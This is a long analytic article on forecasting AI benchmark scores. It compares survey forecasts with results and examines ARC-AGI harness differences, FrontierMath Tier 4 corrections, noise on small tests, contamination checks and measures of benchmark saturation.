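The 38 resolved questions also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Across all of them, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well. The result therefore gives little reason to trust a straight-line extrapolation on a benchmark like MATH.

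Private information was another advantage. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### Forecasts for 2025

A larger survey found that forecasters could do well even in a year of rapid progress. The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and published the results below. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result, which would be about 80% for a well-calibrated group.

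| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The figures marked "after o3" include results from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that arrived around the time of the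 survey.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, which is close to ideal. But only around four in ten respondents gave an interval, and those who did may have been more careful. The OSWorld figure also seems to predate a correction that raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

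Forecasts missed by the most on Cybench. Some respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because these would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They were predicting what developers would publish as well as what models could do, and they were wrong about what developers would publish. Others thought the benchmark was hard and did not use its past trend. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected developers to optimise for a popular benchmark and assumed that scores would soon approach the ceiling.

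The median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before o3 and around 10% too high afterwards, which makes the forecast look less impressive. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a version of the question with 22 forecasters, shows a latest estimate of 42.4%, which is also very close to the result. Expertise did not guarantee a good forecast. One of Epoch AI's writers predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%, and later admitted reading too much into o3's sudden gain.

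Not all of the starting and final scores are comparable. OpenAI's own tests gave o3 24% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI, whose tests produced the final score, found at most 18.7% for the same model. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts were partly about a version of the test that did not exist when they were made.

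The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their accuracy might therefore reflect only a general expectation of fast progress in a year when progress was fast. The survey gives some evidence against this explanation. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant.

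### LiveCodeBench Pro and a test with 15 problems

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of more than 330 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, and 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

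OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress. But a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

The forecast of 14% was too low, because under the rules the question can no longer resolve below 33%. The miss is weaker evidence of how much the models had improved. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The forecast corresponds to about two, so it was off by about three problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

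A small test also makes records easier to set. If a model can solve a fifth of such problems on average, it has about a 16% chance of solving five or more in a set of 15. Over four separate sets, it has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once. A forecaster who correctly predicts the model's average ability will therefore underestimate the best published score unless the forecast allows for the number of attempts.

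### The direction of the errors

Most of the large errors in forecasting language-model benchmarks have been underestimates. In the most recent broad review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. His own forecasts from March 2025 were also too low.

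Forecasts also overshoot often enough that a forecaster should not simply raise every prediction. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, was too aggressive. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. An older analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021, cited in Open Philanthropy's review of Metaculus forecasts, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast. A contributor to *Personal forecasting retrospective* cited the same finding as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from MATH and MMLU alone. That was sensible advice in 2022, but the later misses on Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro have strengthened the case that forecasts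 for difficult benchmarks tend to be too low.

Recent information seems to matter more to forecast accuracy than how low a score starts. FrontierMath started at 2% and the median forecast was within a point of the result, whereas Cybench started at 35% and the forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters predicted MATH scores well once they had seen Minerva's, and their FrontierMath forecasts improved once they had seen o3's. They did badly on MATH in 2022 and on LiveCodeBench Pro because the scores jumped after they had answered.

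## ARC-AGI: results that depend on who builds and who tests

Larger language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI for four years, and then one laboratory's new system solved most of it. ARC-AGI is a series of three benchmarks of puzzles and games that require reasoning but no specialist knowledge. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs the tests.

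### Grids and games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple example, each first grid has several green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the second grid is the same except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles helps little.

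ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but has more complex tasks (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, people can solve all the games.

The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical person would get. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

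ARC Prize publishes some puzzles and holds others back. Its main scores for commercial models come from "semi-private" puzzles, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test.

### Four flat years and one jump

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A straight line through those two points would reach 90% in about 2092.

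Programs written for the puzzles did much better. Simple programs that tried many combinations of operations had reached up to 50% years earlier, and the best system in ARC Prize's 2024 competition scored 55.5%. A forecaster therefore had to know whether a question covered all programs or only general-purpose language models.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to train its o-series models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. o3 also used a lot of computation on each puzzle, producing 6 samples for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one.

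Chollet argued that nobody could have reached o3's scores by putting more compute into GPT-4, and that further progress depended on new ideas. He speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, using a second model to evaluate them. The flat scores of earlier models support his main point, but the new idea also needed a lot of compute, which OpenAI used both in training and while the model was answering.

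There was some warning, because OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, had scored 18%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had scored 14%, so the advantage of the new method still looked small. As with Minerva on MATH, outsiders saw how much a new method could do only when a laboratory published the result.

OpenAI had trained the record-setting system on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Customers also could not use the system. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The December score therefore would not have counted toward a forecasting question about "a publicly available model".

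### The price of an answer

The 87.5% run used about 172 times as much compute as the 75.7% run. At ARC Prize's current prices, the total cost rose from $2,680 to $456,000, or about $38,000 for each of the roughly 12 additional puzzles solved. Few organisations would pay that much for a test result. To predict the score, even a forecaster who knew everything about o3 would have had to guess how much OpenAI was willing to spend.

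Even the estimated cost of a finished run can change. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize used estimates. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted the original figure of $6,677 for 6 samples on each of the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize later raised it tenfold. For the semi-private run, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, gives a cost of about $200 per puzzle, which ARC Prize cut to $26 the following month. ARC Prize's leaderboard limited the cost of the whole test to $10,000. At $26 per puzzle, o3 was well under the limit, but at $200 it would have exceeded it by about $10,000.

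The same performance soon became much cheaper. According to the forum post, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% in November 2025 at $0.49 per puzzle, about a fiftieth of the current estimate for o3. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. A cost limit can therefore delay a milestone by about a year without ruling it out.

### From 3% to 95%, and from 0.5% to 100%

Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it even with high compute. The released o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By December, the winner of a public competition with a tight compute budget had scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. By then ARC Prize also listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for about $30. The competition used a separate set of puzzles, so its score is not strictly comparable with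 the other two.

The table gives the main results since then. Most of the figures from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | not yet released |
| March 2026 | best model at the release of ARC-AGI-3 | – | 0.50% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% |
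| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

In May 2026, forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, neither better than the best score when the benchmark was released. Four months later, a model got a nearly perfect score.

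The designers at ARC Prize were surprised too. Before the launch, they had expected AI systems to need more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. But in one of the two test setups, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### Two settings and 37 points

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The dispute behind them began in July, when OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model then had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

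OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning from one action to the next and summarising old material instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much text produced. OpenAI argued that these settings match how people use its models. It ran the comparison itself, and on public games, but its explanation is convincing because a player who forgets its plans after each move will struggle to learn a game.

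ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard setup without provider-specific features to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. A common setup can suit one company's models better than another's, but if every company chooses its own, an outsider cannot tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the model.

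ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
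|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort than with the Standard harness at the highest effort. Unlike in o3's test, spending more did not lead to a better score. The most expensive run scored 35.2%. It probably cost so much because a model that does not understand a game takes many more actions.

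The harness explains only part of the gain from Sol to Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a rise of 55 points in two months. ARC Prize's list of results also mixes harnesses, with Sol's Standard score and Astra's Provider Adapter score in one column. A forecaster who fits a curve to that column will credit the models with a gain that partly comes from the change of harness.

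Outside developers can also build harnesses, and TNW reports that one from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. This result should be treated with some caution because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts outside results on ARC-AGI-3 only as self-reported scores on public games. Still, it suggests that a model released in July could do far more than its official score showed.

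### One question with several answers

A forecasting question such as "Will a model pass 90% on ARC-AGI by September 2026?" leaves out details that the answer depends on.

| Rule | Answer | Deciding result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, any cost | yes | GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.5% in July |
| ARC-AGI-3, before 1 September, official scores | no | Claude Opus 5, 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3, before 1 October, Provider Adapter allowed | yes | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% |
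| ARC-AGI-3, early September, Standard harness only | no | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, early September, total cost under $10,000 | no | GPT-6 Astra, over $17,300 |

The cost rule is plausible, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more. If the last two rules ran to the end of September, their outcomes would be unclear, because ARC Prize lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37% on 29 September without giving its harness or cost. If the threshold were 99% instead of 90%, the effort setting would also matter, because only one of Astra's runs reached 99%.

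A forecaster who gives a single probability for the vague question is therefore averaging over several questions. If they think there is an 80% chance of success with the Provider Adapter and a 20% chance with the Standard harness, and have no idea which one the judge will use, they should say 50%, which would be a poor forecast under either rule.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

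ARC-AGI gives only a few examples of how much developers differ. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a general pattern across about 7,000 models, including partly trained versions, on six other benchmarks. It compared each model's score with the compute used for pretraining, the initial training on text, to find how well a developer could do with that amount.

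They did not use the single best score at each level of compute, because one odd result could distort it. Instead they estimated the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models with that much pretraining compute do not exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

q(C) = y₀ + H × σ(a + b log₁₀ C)

Here C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, H is its height, and a and b set its position and steepness. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With y₀ = 0.10, H = 0.80, b = 2 and a midpoint of 10²³ operations, the curve gives about 20% at 10²² operations, 50% at 10²³ and 80% at 10²⁴.

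The fitting procedure keeps the curve near the top of the scores by penalising it about 49 times as heavily for being below a model's score as for being the same distance above. As a result, about 2% of the models lie above the best-fitting curve.

Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to models from one period and checked them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is good evidence that the curves are fairly stable, although a two-point error can mean that 4% of models beat the curve instead of 2%. They tested the curves only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so the test provides little evidence about much larger models.

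In a related analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of their data. A forecast that assumed a fixed limit for small models on mathematics would have been far too low. They estimated a smaller rise, from 15% to 52%, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

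Most models score below the boundary, often by a wide margin, even when they used similar amounts of pretraining compute. Models that had only been through pretraining were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. This suggests that developers differ most in what they do after pretraining, and that a laboratory behind on mathematics could improve a lot without a bigger pretraining run. The gap doesn't measure skill alone, because many of the models are variants of the same base model and some developers were probably not trying to improve at mathematics.

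Pretraining compute also omits much of what affected ARC-AGI scores. On a graph of scores against pretraining compute, o3's 75.7% and 87.5% would appear at the same compute, as would Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new type of training could raise the boundary, but their method would detect this only after the new models had appeared. The 98th-percentile curve is also not enough to predict the record. Among 500 models with the same compute, about ten should score above the curve, but it does not show how far above it the best one will be.

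### Do other laboratories catch up within months?

People often reply that it hardly matters which laboratory finds a method, because several usually reach similar scores within months. The ARC-AGI results mostly support this for the three leading laboratories, but the time they take to catch up varies.

| Score | First laboratory | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI, December 2024 | Google, November 2025 |
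| 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 | Google, February 2026 | Anthropic by 9 June, OpenAI by 9 July |
| 90% on ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI, 9 July 2026 | Anthropic, 24 July; Google, 13 October |
| 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI, early September 2026 | Google, 13 October; Anthropic, 9 November |

Google took eleven months to match o3's best score, nearly the full length of a one-year forecast. The later gaps range from about two weeks to five months. Some of them may overstate how far behind a laboratory was. For example, ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September, so Anthropic may have had a model capable of 90% well before November. The list also does not give the harness used for the later scores.

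The reply fails for ARC-AGI-3 outside these three companies. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, a DeepSeek model scored 5.81% in October, and a Thinking Machines model scored 2.55% in November. Some of these models are smaller, but the DeepSeek model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so a developer can be close to the leaders on an old benchmark and far behind on a new one.

The delays are useful for predicting when a second laboratory will reach a score, but much less useful for predicting when the first will. After Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, a forecaster could reasonably have expected Google and OpenAI to reach about 30% by the autumn. ARC Prize's entries dated 2 September list Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35.00% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 99.95%.

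## FrontierMath Tier 4: how a benchmark reaches its ceiling

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, because leading models' scores on older tests such as MATH had become too close together. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. The first three tiers range from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems at the early doctoral level. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems.

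According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4. Each author did a few weeks of research in their own field and turned the result into one problem. A model can run code while it works, and it gets a point only if its final answer is right. Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

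The table shows how the record rose. The figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and news reports.

| Date | System | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best model at launch | about 5% | original |
| late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
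| early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician | 48% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

Epoch called Tier 4 saturated in September, after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. 量子位 explains that Epoch counted a problem as solved if any model had ever solved it, so the tier could be saturated even though Astra did not solve every problem in its scored run.

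These scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem but reran only some of the recent models. Two months later, Epoch fixed a grading error on one problem and a wording mistake in another, then adjusted earlier scores. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The 48% came from a system of AI agents, described in Foxxelabs' *Google's AI Co-Mathematician Solves FrontierMath Tier 4 Problems*. Astra's 97.6% is its best result at any level of effort.

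The biggest change came in June 2026, when Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. This could account for much of the jump from 48% to 88%. Google's system had solved 23 of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private and uses for scoring. If it had failed all 7 removed problems, its score without them would be 23 out of 41, or 56%. If it had also failed the 12 faulty problems but could solve them all once corrected, it would score 35 out of 41, or 85%. That is the extreme case, but a forecaster who draws one line through the whole table will mistake some of the effect of Epoch's repairs for improvement in the models.

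### The S-shaped curve

Scores on a benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose the best model's ability rises steadily, and the test has a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. The score will rise slowly at first, then quickly as the model reaches the many problems of middling difficulty, and slowly again when only the hardest are left. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

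s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the score as a fraction, t is the date, t₀ is the date on which the score reaches 50%, and k sets how fast the score rises. The slope is k × s × (1 − s), which is greatest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. A forecaster can fit the curve easily because ln(s / (1 − s)) rises in a straight line over time.

Scores of 5% in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026 give a k of about 0.29 per month. At the start, this curve rises by only 1.4 points a month. A straight line with that slope would reach just 19% by May 2026, so a linear forecast made near the floor is too low. By May the curve is rising by about 7 points a month. A straight line with that slope would reach 100% in a little over seven months, when the curve would be at only 88%, so the linear forecast becomes too high as it approaches the ceiling.

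For September 2026, the logistic curve gives 74%, while a straight line through the same two scores gives 65%. Both are well below Astra's 97.6%, although that score is from the corrected test.

### Noise on a test with 43 problems

A small test makes the fitted curve uncertain. If the n problems are a random sample of similar ones and a model solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Two of Tier 4's 43 problems are public, and Epoch scores models only on the other 41. Each of those is worth 2.4 points, and the standard error at a score of 50% is about 7.8 points.

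The 48% score in May 2026 had a standard error of about 7 points. The logistic forecast for September was 74%, but it would have been 66% if the May score had been one standard error lower and 81% if it had been one standard error higher.

Scores also vary when a model takes the same test twice. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but Epoch AI reports that it solved eight different problems in total, so it solved only four both times. For a question about the score on exactly these problems, the relevant noise is this variation between runs. It is smaller than the standard error above because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

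### Broken problems and false ceilings

If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Enough faulty problems can hold scores down while models keep improving. On one public FrontierMath problem, several models found the right answer to the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different question.

Errors were much more common than Epoch had thought. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. 量子位 reports that OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The final figure, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, was 42%, or 147 of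 the original 350.

In Tier 4, 19 problems needed correction or removal. If no model could score on any of them, the highest possible score on the 48 private problems was about 60%, and a score of 48% was four fifths of that ceiling. Changing the numerator of the logistic curve from 1 to 0.60 accounts for this. With the same two scores, the adjusted curve predicts 57% on the original test for September 2026, which is about 95% of the sound problems. That is close to Astra's score on the corrected test, but the agreement is partly luck. The curve is fitted to only two noisy scores, models may have been able to score on some of the faulty problems, and nobody knew the ceiling in time to use it.

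In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI tried to estimate a ceiling for Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a typical run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. All the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57%, and Epoch estimated that this share would level off below 70% even with unlimited further runs. After allowing for errors in 10% of problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for models of the time. Epoch later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in these tiers, so many of the unsolved problems may have been flawed rather than too hard.

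The same article repeated a projection that the best score on Tiers 1–3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original version early that year, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June. A forecaster would have needed to know which version would be used to judge the forecast.

OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software repairs in the 2025 forecasting survey. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. This is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model can pass those tests only by knowing details that the task leaves out, its score should level off at around 84%,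 below the survey's median forecast of 88%.

### Mastery, leaks and broken items

Models with nearly equal scores may have mastered the material, seen the questions in training, or all be failing the same broken items. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified as an example of a plateau caused by the test. It cites OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly depended on how much of the underlying code the models had seen in training. Leaks and broken tests can also make each other harder to detect, since a model that has memorised the official solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

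One way to check for leaks is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer has and questions it doesn't. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems but the solutions to only 237. The model solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison shows no sign of a large leak but could easily miss a small one.

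A stronger check is to test models on new questions of the same type. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models had seen these flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra's perfect score was a poor guide to its performance on recent flaws, perhaps because it had memorised the older ones, though the newer ones may also have been harder to exploit.

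Reading a model's solutions can help confirm that it has mastered the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the paper. This was not cheating, because Epoch allows models to look up mathematical papers. By contrast, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, described earlier AI attempts that relied on numerical shortcuts and said that Astra's solution was close to his own.

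### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its best models have statistically similar scores and are close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are similar but low, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of model may still spread them out. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

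S = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two scores divided by an estimate of its standard error. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with that error, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high. Akhtar and colleagues replaced n, the number of questions, with √n in the usual standard error so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate the results.

By this measure, Tier 4 was not saturated when Epoch said it was. Astra had scored 97.6%, and the fifth-best model, GPT-5.5, had scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. With 41 problems, R is about 1.2 and S about 0.2, which counts as low. If the fifth-best model reached 90%, S would rise to 0.72. Epoch judged whether any problem was still beyond AI, whereas the index measures whether the test can still rank the leading models. Both are reasonable,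 but anyone writing a forecasting question about saturation has to choose one.

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had a high index. This count depends on the use of √n in the index. Replacing √n with n left the benchmarks in almost the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band, out of five. The index also has no term for how close the scores are to the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

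Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, at 54.5% of those over five years old and 42.9% of those under two. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the factors together. The result for the number of questions follows partly from how the index is defined, because a test with more questions has a smaller standard error.

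Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a useful effect. Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was one of the study's examples, and models have since scored at least 95% on its first two versions, so expert work seems to delay saturation more than prevent it.

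### Why new benchmarks start near zero

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) describes a cycle in which saturated tests create a constant need for harder ones. A test that every model passes cannot rank them, so designers pick problems that current models fail, and first scores on a new benchmark are therefore low.

A score near zero on a new benchmark is weak evidence that the task will stay hard for long. Suppose a mathematician writes 200 problems, gives them to the best available model and keeps the 50 that it fails. The model scores 0% on the resulting benchmark, although it solved three quarters of the original problems. Some of its failures were probably bad luck, so it might solve a few on a second attempt without any improvement.

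The pattern continued after Tier 4. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were still unsettled as of August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, with a budget of $300 per problem.

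This format removes the risk of a wrong answer key, although someone can still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean. But nobody knows how many of the 68 conjectures are within anyone's reach, so forecasters don't know the ceiling of the S-shaped curve. Solutions will also leak into training data as people publish them. Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends, so the set of problems behind the score will change over time.

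### Forecasting the score, the date and the next test

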